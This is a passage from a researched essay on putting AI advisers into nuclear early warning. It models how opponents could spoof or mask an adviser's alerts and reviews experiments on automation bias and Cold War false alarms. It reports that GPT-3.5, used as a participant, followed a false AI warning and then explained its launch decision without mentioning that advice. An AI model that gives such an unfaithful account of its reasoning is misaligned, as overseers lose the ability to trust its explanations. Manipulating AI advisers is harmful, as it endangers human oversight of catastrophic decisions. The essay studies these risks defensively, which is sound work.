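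Better accuracy does not solve the problem. If spoofing succeeds in 1 per cent of quiet periods, even an adviser that never made an accidental error would reach a likelihood ratio of only 100. This ceiling is a simple case of a result that the statistician Peter Huber proved in 1965. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) explains that when an adversary may corrupt a certain share of the data, the test with the best worst-case performance keeps every likelihood ratio between an upper and a lower limit. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), these limits prevent a few contaminated observations from dominating the evidence. If the adversary can corrupt too much of the data, no useful test exists. In the example, this would happen if an opponent could dictate the adviser's output about half the time, in both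 attacks and quiet periods. Alarms would then be equally common in both and provide no evidence of an attack.

Saha and Ramdas extend Huber's test to an adversary who adapts to earlier observations, but they still limit how much the adversary can corrupt at each step. Someone with lasting access to a warning network might not face that limit. If two alarms from the adviser each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being spoofed, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 9,600. If whoever spoofed the first could always spoof the second, the ratio would stay at about 98. Repeated alarms from the same adviser may therefore add almost no evidence.

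### Comparison with no adviser

The model can also show when an adviser that an opponent can manipulate is still better than none. Let e₀ be the error rate of the warning system without the adviser, e₁ the rate with an adviser that nobody manipulates, and e₂ the rate when someone does manipulate it. If the chance of manipulation is q, the average error rate with the adviser is (1 − q) × e₁ + q × e₂. Setting this equal to e₀ gives the break-even chance of manipulation:

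q = (e₀ − e₁) ÷ (e₂ − e₁)

The top line is the share of ordinary errors that the adviser prevents, and the bottom line is the extra error that manipulation causes. If the probability of manipulation is greater than q, the adviser does more harm than good.

Suppose officers falsely report an attack in 0.02 per cent of quiet periods without the adviser and in 0.01 per cent with it, and that they believe every spoofed alarm. The break-even chance of a successful spoof is then about 0.01 per cent per quiet period. The worked example assumes 1 per cent, which is a hundred times higher. If officers rejected nine out of ten spoofed alarms, the break-even chance would rise to about 0.1 per cent, still a tenth of the assumed risk.

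Suppose officers miss 5 per cent of attacks without the adviser and 1 per cent with it when no attacks are masked. If they always assume there is no attack when the adviser detects none, they will miss as many attacks with it as without it once an opponent masks about 4 per cent of them. But masking could never make the adviser worse than none if officers still caught as many masked attacks as they would have caught without it. They would have to keep searching the sensor data as carefully as before, even when the adviser had found nothing.

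The break-even chance is low when the adviser prevents few ordinary errors. Meyer and Kuchar find that the possible gains from adding an alert are often small. They measure a detector's sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between its typical readings with and without a signal. A person and an alert that each have a sensitivity of 1 can together reach about 1.3 at best. An alert with a sensitivity of 0.5 raises the person's 1 to only about 1.08. An alert with a sensitivity of 2 raises it to 2.06, but almost all of that performance comes from the alert. These results assume that the person and the alert have independent information, so the real gains are probably smaller.

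Cold War records suggest how often American warning went wrong without such software. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues describe three levels of alert. Operators called a Missile Display Conference when one sensor system indicated a possible attack, and a Threat Assessment Conference if a second system supported it. A Missile Attack Conference brought in the president. From 1977 to 1983, operators called between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, but no more than two Threat Assessment Conferences in any year. The United States is not known to have held a Missile Attack Conference.

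If these figures are still roughly typical, a learned adviser could save crews a lot of checking at the lowest level. At the highest level it would have few false reports left to prevent, so even rare successful spoofing could outweigh its benefit there. However, the figures are more than 40 years old and do not include a crisis like that of 1962. Barrett and colleagues assume that both the United States and Russia would accept weaker evidence in a crisis, so ordinary false alarms could reach higher levels. An adviser that corrected them would be more valuable then, but an opponent might also have more reason to spoof it.

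An adviser may also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Using the figures above, suppose it lowers the rate of missed attacks by 4 percentage points, while spoofing raises the rate of false reports by about 1 percentage point. If both errors are equally bad, the adviser is worth having only when the probability of a missile attack in that period exceeds about 20 per cent. If missing an attack is ten times worse than a false report, this threshold falls to about 2 per cent. If a false report is ten times worse, it rises to about 71 per cent.

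How bad a missed warning is compared with a false report depends partly on strategy. Barrett and colleagues note that both countries keep forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, which makes a missed warning less disastrous. A false report need not lead to war either, because the president can wait. But almost every period is quiet, so the adviser has many more chances to cause a false report than to catch an attack.

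### What the model omits

The model assumes that the officer combines evidence correctly and, in particular, does not count the same evidence twice. Double counting is easy when the officer and the adviser look at the same infrared data. Suppose the officer's own reading of the data has a likelihood ratio of 20, but the adviser's alarm already reflects all the evidence in that reading. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the alarm raises the probability of an attack to 91 per cent. An officer who treats the reading and the alarm as independent will put it at 99.5 per cent.

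Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this double-counting correlation neglect and show that it can make useful advice harmful. Extra information cannot, on average, hurt someone who combines evidence perfectly, because they can ignore it. But in the paper's model, AI advice never improves the decisions of a human who double-counts if the human and the AI share enough information. As the AI improves, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best option in the model. However, the model does not include an opponent who manipulates the AI, and removing the human would also remove the remaining check on a manipulated output. Even someone who combines evidence perfectly is protected from harmful advice only if they know how reliable it is, and an opponent can change that reliability.

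The model also treats the officer's own evidence as fixed, although advice can affect what the officer looks at next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses decisions in which people receive AI advice and then choose what further information to spend resources gathering. The advice can improve or worsen the final decision, depending on how it changes that search. In nuclear warning, a suspicious alarm may prompt the officer to examine the raw data closely, which could help against spoofing. If there is no alarm, the officer may skip the raw data, which could make masking more effective.

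A warning officer also has more choices than yes or no. Blair's teams give an initial confidence rating and update it as radar data arrive. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must either alert a decision-maker at once or wait for more evidence. Waiting gives the officer a chance to expose a spoof, but it uses minutes the president may need.

The model also doesn't cover a sensor or adviser that produces no data. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried that an unexplained outage might be sabotage, and if it had lost a sensor to presumed hostile action during a nuclear crisis, it would have treated the loss as a positive sign of attack. An opponent could then raise the officer's suspicion by disabling equipment, without faking a missile.

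Finally, nobody knows most of the probabilities a real officer would need. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that estimates for American nuclear warning may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them is thin. Barrett and colleagues found no applicable historical case for estimating the chance that a leader would launch missiles in response to a mistaken attack warning in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The model in this section can show how the result depends on the chance of spoofing or masking, but its percentages are not estimates of the risk in any existing warning system. It also does not show how often officers would believe a spoofed alarm, which experiments would have to measure.

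## Spoofed alerts: how often people follow wrong advice

An undergraduate thesis comes closest to testing how people respond to a spoofed nuclear warning. Its online summary, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes a crisis simulation modelled on Petrov's situation. An AI system indicates that an enemy nuclear attack is likely, but the warning data that participants can read suggest otherwise. Other experiments, including one that tested future army officers, have more participants but use tasks that are less like nuclear warning.

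### A false warning of a North Korean launch

The thesis's 113 participants each worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis they saw 25 early-warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as "no abnormalities", and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of a language model fine-tuned on military data, but the researcher controlled its content.

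The first four crises served as training, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched all four outcomes, while in another the AI once mistakenly rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended striking first.

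Among participants whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. With 113 participants in total, the only group counts that fit these percentages are 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The group with the reliable AI therefore launched about eight more times than it would have at the rate of the group without AI. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between these two groups runs from 4 to 40 percentage points, so the false warning very probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

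The launch rate probably understates how many people the warning influenced. Across all the crises, participants tended to strike once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61 per cent. The AI's figure was only slightly higher, at 67 per cent, so someone who had judged the risk to be 20 per cent and moved halfway towards the AI's figure would have reached only about 44 per cent and held fire. A warning officer who moved that far might well report medium confidence, which in Blair's account is enough for the staff to call the president.

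The AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so it contained no new evidence. Following it could still be reasonable, because the software had been right four times out of four and participants could infer that it read the indicators better than they did.

Seeing the AI fail once during training removed the effect. Participants who had seen this failure launched about as often as those without AI, and the false warning did not significantly raise their estimates of the risk. But that failure was also a false alarm, so it prepared them for the same error they met in the test. The test contained only a false warning, so it is unclear whether these participants had become better at judging the AI's advice or would have ignored a correct warning too.

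The thesis also used two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as participants, with ten runs in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the test crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation did not mention the advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Both models are old and ten runs is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on one language model to catch another's errors if it can read the other's output.

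The participants were a poor match for warning officers. About two thirds reported no relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had a military affiliation. They also had to make a president's decision, which is far more drastic than reporting an assessment. No group received the same false assessment from a human expert, so the thesis can't show whether participants trusted machines in particular or advice in general.

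### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The comparison group had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

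Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, using a guide to three distinguishing features: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. In most of the harder rounds, one of the features was completely hidden.

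Participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. Participants read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Combining these three factors gave eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

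In the paper's main comparison, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time in the easier rounds, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These percentages are misleadingly low because only about half of the rounds counted offered a chance to follow wrong advice. The totals used, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice, right or wrong.

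A separate regression in the paper covers only the rounds with wrong advice. It predicts that the public would follow that advice 18.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1). The cadets still did much better than the public, but they followed about one piece of wrong advice in 12, not the one in 26 that the main comparison suggests.

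Even the higher rates probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer. If someone's first answer was already wrong, the wrong advice matched it, so there was no switch to count. During practice, the public got 52 per cent of answers right, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77 per cent. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the public's correct answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because time pressure probably made the timed rounds harder.

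The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often participants changed their answers after any advice, good or bad. Its summary tables show 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, but the text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Counting the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, would lower the rates only slightly. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

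It is less clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were better at identifying aircraft, but in the regression neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Military training may have helped, though Kahn and colleagues admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and took the survey three years after the public did, when public familiarity with AI had grown a great deal. Kahn and colleagues argue that this growth matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about performance on the task itself, but a weaker one about people's willingness to distrust a machine.

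According to the text, the cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that their adviser had completed extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair if test results predict how the adviser will perform. But an opponent who has found a weakness can make even a thoroughly tested adviser wrong, and the cadets' greater trust in a tested adviser would then make them more likely to believe it. Any adviser in nuclear warning would presumably have passed extensive tests before a crew saw its output.

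### When there is nothing left to check

People followed unreliable advice far more often in two simulations of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or allies.

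A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that it would disagree at random in half the rounds. When it disagreed, the students reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers and the online participants reversed 67.3 per cent. Almost nobody changed an answer the robot agreed with.

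The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. After an objection, the students' accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In the online experiment, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, but those online still rated the robot as better than themselves at the task.

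Physical presence made no detectable difference in the laboratory, where some students faced a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it on a screen. In the online version, people still reversed their decisions 65.1 per cent of the time in response to a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. Of these formats, the text box is the closest to a warning display, so a designer could not expect to solve the problem by making the adviser look less human.

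The main difference from the aircraft task is that participants could not check the advice, because the symbol had disappeared and they had only an uncertain memory of it. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them. Among the students, average confidence was 49 out of 100 for those who changed their answers and 66 for those who kept them. The West Point rates come from rounds in which the evidence stayed visible. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because participants could not always have verified the advice in them.

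The students' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was also random. A nuclear warning officer who had misread an ambiguous signal as a launch might likewise become more confident after a spoofed alert and raise a medium-confidence report to high.

More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. The paper's models imply that the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer had been "enemy". For the decision to fire, the odds differed more than twofold. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to cause harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

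A warning officer might show the same reluctance to report an attack. But assessing a threat is more like labelling the picture than firing the missile, and the reluctance was weaker for labelling.

### Machine advice or any advice

In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people followed human analysts about as readily as AI. They changed their answers most often for a human when told the adviser had completed extensive testing and training, but more often for an AI when told the adviser was still in training. With a well-tested AI, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds, less often than those who had done badly in practice. With a well-tested human, the rate was about 24 per cent regardless of practice score.

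The West Point comparison also found little difference between the effects of AI and human advice. By the lower set of figures, the public switched 12.1 per cent of the time after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice, while the cadets switched 6.5 and 6.1 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser in their experiments, so some of the deference they found may be what unsure people would show any confident partner.

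If a false alert from software misleads an officer no more often than a false report from a colleague, replacing a human analyst with software does not by itself make the officer easier to mislead, which weakens a common argument against advisory AI. Distrusting correct advice from software can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

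The equality concerns only how people respond to wrong advice, not how easily an opponent can make the advice wrong. Two analysts may interpret the same misleading data differently, but two copies of a classifier will give the same wrong answer. An officer can also ask a colleague what they saw and whether they considered another explanation. The aircraft experiment removed this advantage because both advisers delivered a single line of text. Software that supplements the advice an officer already receives is also another source of persuasive errors.

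### Would serving officers do better?

The cadets were about 23 years old and had not yet served as officers. Warning crews have more training and know their own sensors. They also know that a mistake could be catastrophic, so they may check more carefully than people do in a 12-minute survey. Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers some support for the idea that knowledge helps. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

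Evidence from other professions is less reassuring. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. It compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear settings and concludes that experts working with highly accurate systems do less independent checking, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails.

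Experience with a good adviser can also make an officer more likely to follow its wrong advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that people trust an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the thesis, four good assessments were enough to produce a large effect. A crew at Buckley sees at least six missiles even on a quiet shift, so an adviser there could build a much longer record of success. Nearly all of that record would concern tests and regional wars, but the crew might trust the adviser just as much during an alert about an attack on the United States.

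Individual judgement varies as well. The Stanley Center argues that another officer in Petrov's place might well have trusted the warning system, and that an officer used to automated recommendations might question it less today. Most participants in the thesis did resist the false warning. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets. Results from such experiments would be more useful for nuclear warning, particularly if the participants had worked with an accurate adviser for months before it gave them a false alert.

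### Random errors and chosen ones

In all these experiments, the researchers staged the wrong advice or produced it at random. An attacker would choose when the adviser fails and might also influence what else the officer sees. The results vary with how much other evidence people had to check the advice against.

| Experiment and participants | Evidence available for checking | Response to false or random advice |
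|---|---|---|
| Thesis, people whose AI had been reliable | 25 visible indicators | 31.4% launched, against 8.8% without AI |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Visible aircraft features | 18.2% switched to the wrong answer |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Visible aircraft features | 8.3% switched to the wrong answer |
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Memory only | 58.3% reversed when the robot disagreed |
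| Holbrook and colleagues, online participants | Memory only | 67.3% reversed when the robot disagreed |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because ordering a nuclear strike is harder than changing a label and the drone figures count only disagreements. The pattern is still relevant, because the tasks resemble different ways of spoofing an adviser. The thesis and the easy aircraft rounds are like an attack on the adviser's input alone, which leaves the officer's own display correct. The drone task is closer to an attack that leaves the officer no correct display, but it probably understates the risk, since participants' memories were vague but nobody had falsified them.

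The timing of a false alert also matters, because a warning officer should be far harder to convince on a quiet day than in a crisis. In the drone study, each series of pictures contained as many enemies as allies, so a participant with a poor memory started near even odds, and one piece of advice could reasonably decide the answer. The thesis is more realistic in this respect because all its scenarios were crises.

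If each spoofed alert had an independent 8.3 per cent chance of being believed, ten attempts would give a 58 per cent chance of at least one success. But the thesis suggests that one exposed false alarm can make people much more sceptical of the next, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker would therefore do best to exploit the weakness only once, against an adviser with no known false alarms.

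In the previous section's break-even calculation, the limit was a 0.01 per cent chance of a spoof per quiet period if officers believed every spoofed alarm. If they believed only 8.3 per cent, as the cadets did with wrong advice, the limit would rise to about 0.12 per cent. With the thesis's increase of 23 percentage points instead, it would be about 0.04 per cent.

If people rejected 11 out of 12 false alerts, an opponent would thus have to spoof the adviser about 12 times as often to get the same number accepted. That is a real benefit, but it may not be enough against a capable opponent. The cadets also reached this rejection rate only when they could see the evidence that proved the advice wrong.

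## What the clock leaves time to check

Unlike the cadets in the aircraft task, a warning officer has to find the evidence against a wrong alert. To overrule an alert, the officer has to get data that the adviser has not processed, work out whether those data contradict the alert or just don't support it yet, and convince other command centres that may be looking at the same alert. On Blair's timeline, the officer has about three minutes before the first confidence report.

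No public source reports how long these steps take a present-day crew. The best substitute is a set of Cold War false alarms, because American officials recorded within days what staff at each command centre saw and when. Accidents in older equipment caused these alarms, so they show only how fast crews could find an error that nobody was trying to hide.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that only four alerts between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of the three levels.

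### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. UPI (2019) attributes the alarm to a launch drill, and press reports at the time blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

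*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a warning picture that unmistakably showed an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown conceded to President Jimmy Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. Brown's account is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a memo by the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

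Independent data exposed the error. Some sensors sent their data straight to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places had noticed something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

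Agreeing that the attack was false took longer. Brown wrote that the Threat Assessment Conference did so in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. According to a headline at the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, which contradicts both accounts. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

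An alarm can reach senior officials before the evidence against it does. According to Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and placed it in November 1979, but the date is doubtful because the numbers fit the night-time alarm of June 1980 at least as well.

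If a modern crew worked at the speed Brown describes, an officer would have doubts well before the first confidence report was due, but the command centres would not yet have agreed. The officer could still report no confidence, but would be contradicting a detailed picture of an attack on the basis of a minute's checking.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Nevertheless, less than two minutes after the first display, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

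SAC's display then cleared, but six minutes into the alarm it began to show 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200. The duty officer there called a conference, during which the display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the crews concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the displays at the command centres did not match. The first was especially easy to check. The Department of Defense explained that the same boards displayed both the computer's output and the sensors' indications, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

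A chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with twos in outgoing messages. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed correct. When SAC called, the two sides were looking at different data, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

The alert continued long after the uncertainty had been resolved. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

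NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the error returned. A software change meant to catch the error did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the command centres conferred after two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. This response was fast enough for Blair's timeline, but NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

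Most of the repairs helped people who doubted a warning reach agreement sooner. NORAD got a screen showing its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack warning format for routine line checks. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to a Pentagon summary that Brzezinski sent to Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), a permanent secure telephone connection would allow "even more prompt override" of false computer indications.

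Officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views fit the record, since nobody was about to launch a missile, but crews had started their engines before anyone finished the simplest available check.

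### Alarms that began with a real object

In November 1979 and June 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly, and the error arose later. Two other alarms began when a sensor detected something real. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 3 October 1979) reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

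The other alarm came in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A daily report published by the National Security Archive records that the Threat Assessment Conference ended five minutes after it began, once operators had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

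Sending SAC or the Pentagon direct sensor data would not have settled either case, because the sensor data had raised the alarm. In March the crews needed more tracking, and rereading the same measurement would not have provided it sooner. An officer would face the same difficulty if an opponent deceived the adviser by putting an object in front of a sensor. The officer could see that something was there, but would have to wait or find another source to learn what it was.

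### September 1983: Petrov

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 also came from a sensor system. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the satellites' software mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five missiles. Petrov had the clues already described, the small number of missiles and the silent radars, and he also knew the system was new and relatively untested.

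Messmer wrote four decades later, as did Depp and Scharre, unlike the officials behind the American memos. Neither account gives the number of minutes the officer took, which affects how much the radar clue was worth. In Blair's sequence for a Russian attack on the United States, ground radars detect missiles only ten to 15 minutes after launch. Soviet radars must have faced a similar wait for missiles from the American interior. Until then, the radars would be silent whether the attack was real or not, so their silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and give the officer no evidence either way. Fifteen minutes after the supposed launch, the same silence would be strong evidence of a false alarm.

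If Petrov decided early, he relied mainly on what he expected of an American attack and what he knew about his own equipment.

### Would a spoof leave the same clues?

Defenders of advisory software can fairly cite this record. After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that the design had put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". Pentagon guidance published by the National Security Archive contains almost the same argument made today for keeping machines advisory: short flight times make a partly automated system necessary, the automated parts will sometimes mislead, and human safeguards exist for that reason. The safeguards did work each time, but they relied on clues that an accident had left behind.

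| Alarm | Where the error began | What exposed it | How long that took | Could a spoofer remove the clue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's computers | Independent data from the sensors | Doubts within 1 minute, agreement in 6 to 8 | Only by also changing the direct sensor data |
| 3 June 1980 | Outgoing messages | Independent data, plus an implausible pattern | "Within minutes" | The pattern easily, the independent data as in 1979 |
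| September 1983 | Satellite system | Context and an implausibly small attack, perhaps also silent radars | Not stated | The small number, depending on the method |

The November 1979 alarm comes closest to a well-made spoof. People had designed the simulation to resemble an attack, so the crews could not tell from its pattern that it was false. They still identified it quickly because other data reached them directly. The same one-minute check could detect tampering with the adviser's output alone, but not tampering with the satellite data before it went separately to the adviser and the crews.

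Most of the June 1980 clues would be absent from a spoofed warning, because a spoofer would have no reason to send different numbers to different command centres or report missiles as having already landed. The officer's remaining check would be to compare the warning with direct sensor data.

Petrov's first clue, the small number of missiles, is harder to judge. An intruder in the network could enter 500 missiles as easily as five. A large attack would be much harder to fake for an opponent who had to create heat sources for a satellite to see, so a suspiciously small number could still expose that kind of spoof. The clue would not help much against a country with only a few missiles, because its real attack would also be small. Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new, but that reason for doubt would fade once an adviser had worked well for years.

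A spoof can do harm even if the officer doesn't believe it. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have dealt with a real attack that came while they were still searching for the source of stray data. They described "an air of confusion" in the command posts even after everyone knew the data were false. An opponent could use a clumsy spoof to occupy the crew for five minutes, a large part of the time before a submarine-launched missile lands.

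### Does haste make people trust the machine?

The experiments in the previous section don't show how much more often officers would follow wrong advice if they had less time, because none of them compared short deadlines with much longer ones. The aircraft task came closest, but its two time limits differed by only three seconds.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, offer a psychological reason to expect more reliance on the software. They draw on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic judgement and slower analysis. Under a deadline, people tend to accept the quick answer before the analysis is finished. Their later judgements also stay close to the alert on the screen, an effect called anchoring, and they neglect information they would have to look for. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers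 have a motive to follow the software, because they can blame it if it is wrong but will take the blame personally if they wrongly override it. Petrov was right but, according to Messmer, was still reprimanded for breaking protocol.

This explanation is plausible, but Amoroso and colleagues did not test it on warning crews. Haste may instead make officers worse at reading the sensor data themselves, in which case following a good adviser more often would be sensible, or it may lead them to ignore advice that takes too long to read. An experiment would have to give people the same task with short and long deadlines, with and without advice, and include some wrong advice. Otherwise, a rise in errors under pressure could come from poorer judgement alone rather than from trust in the machine.

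In the 1980 record, time pressure had its clearest effect through a rule that SAC's duty officer must alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, because aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines was reversible, and Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent. But under the rule, even a sceptical officer had to act before checking. A modern crew under a similar rule could act on a spoofed alert without any automation bias.

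### Can faster software give the minutes back?

The usual answer is that AI would relieve the shortage of time. Messmer argues that it can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more fully than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Even a small gain would matter, because Gates put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes, and one extra minute would lengthen it by between 14 and 33 per cent.

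Amoroso and colleagues object that checking the software may use up whatever time it saves. Good average accuracy does not show that a particular alert is right, and learned components can make errors that a human observer would avoid. The officer may therefore need time to check an alert and understand why the software raised it before deciding whether to believe it.

Invented numbers show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose an officer needs 120 seconds to assess a satellite detection unaided, and an adviser produces its answer in 10:

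- If the officer accepts the answer unchecked, the adviser saves 110 seconds but the officer gives no protection against spoofing.
- If a proper check takes 80 seconds, the adviser saves 30.
- If the officer has to repeat the whole assessment, the adviser costs 10 seconds.

The first case saves the most time, but keeping the software advisory achieves nothing in that case. A promise of faster warning therefore means little unless it includes the time for checking.

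But Amoroso and colleagues may overstate how long a check takes. In June 1980 a glance at the same board was enough to raise serious doubt. If a learned component makes an error that no human would make, an officer who can see the original data may notice at once. Checking whether a faint signal is a missile takes longer, because there is no obvious contradiction to find. Software could also save time safely on chores such as lining up radar and satellite records for comparison, as long as the officer can still see the originals.

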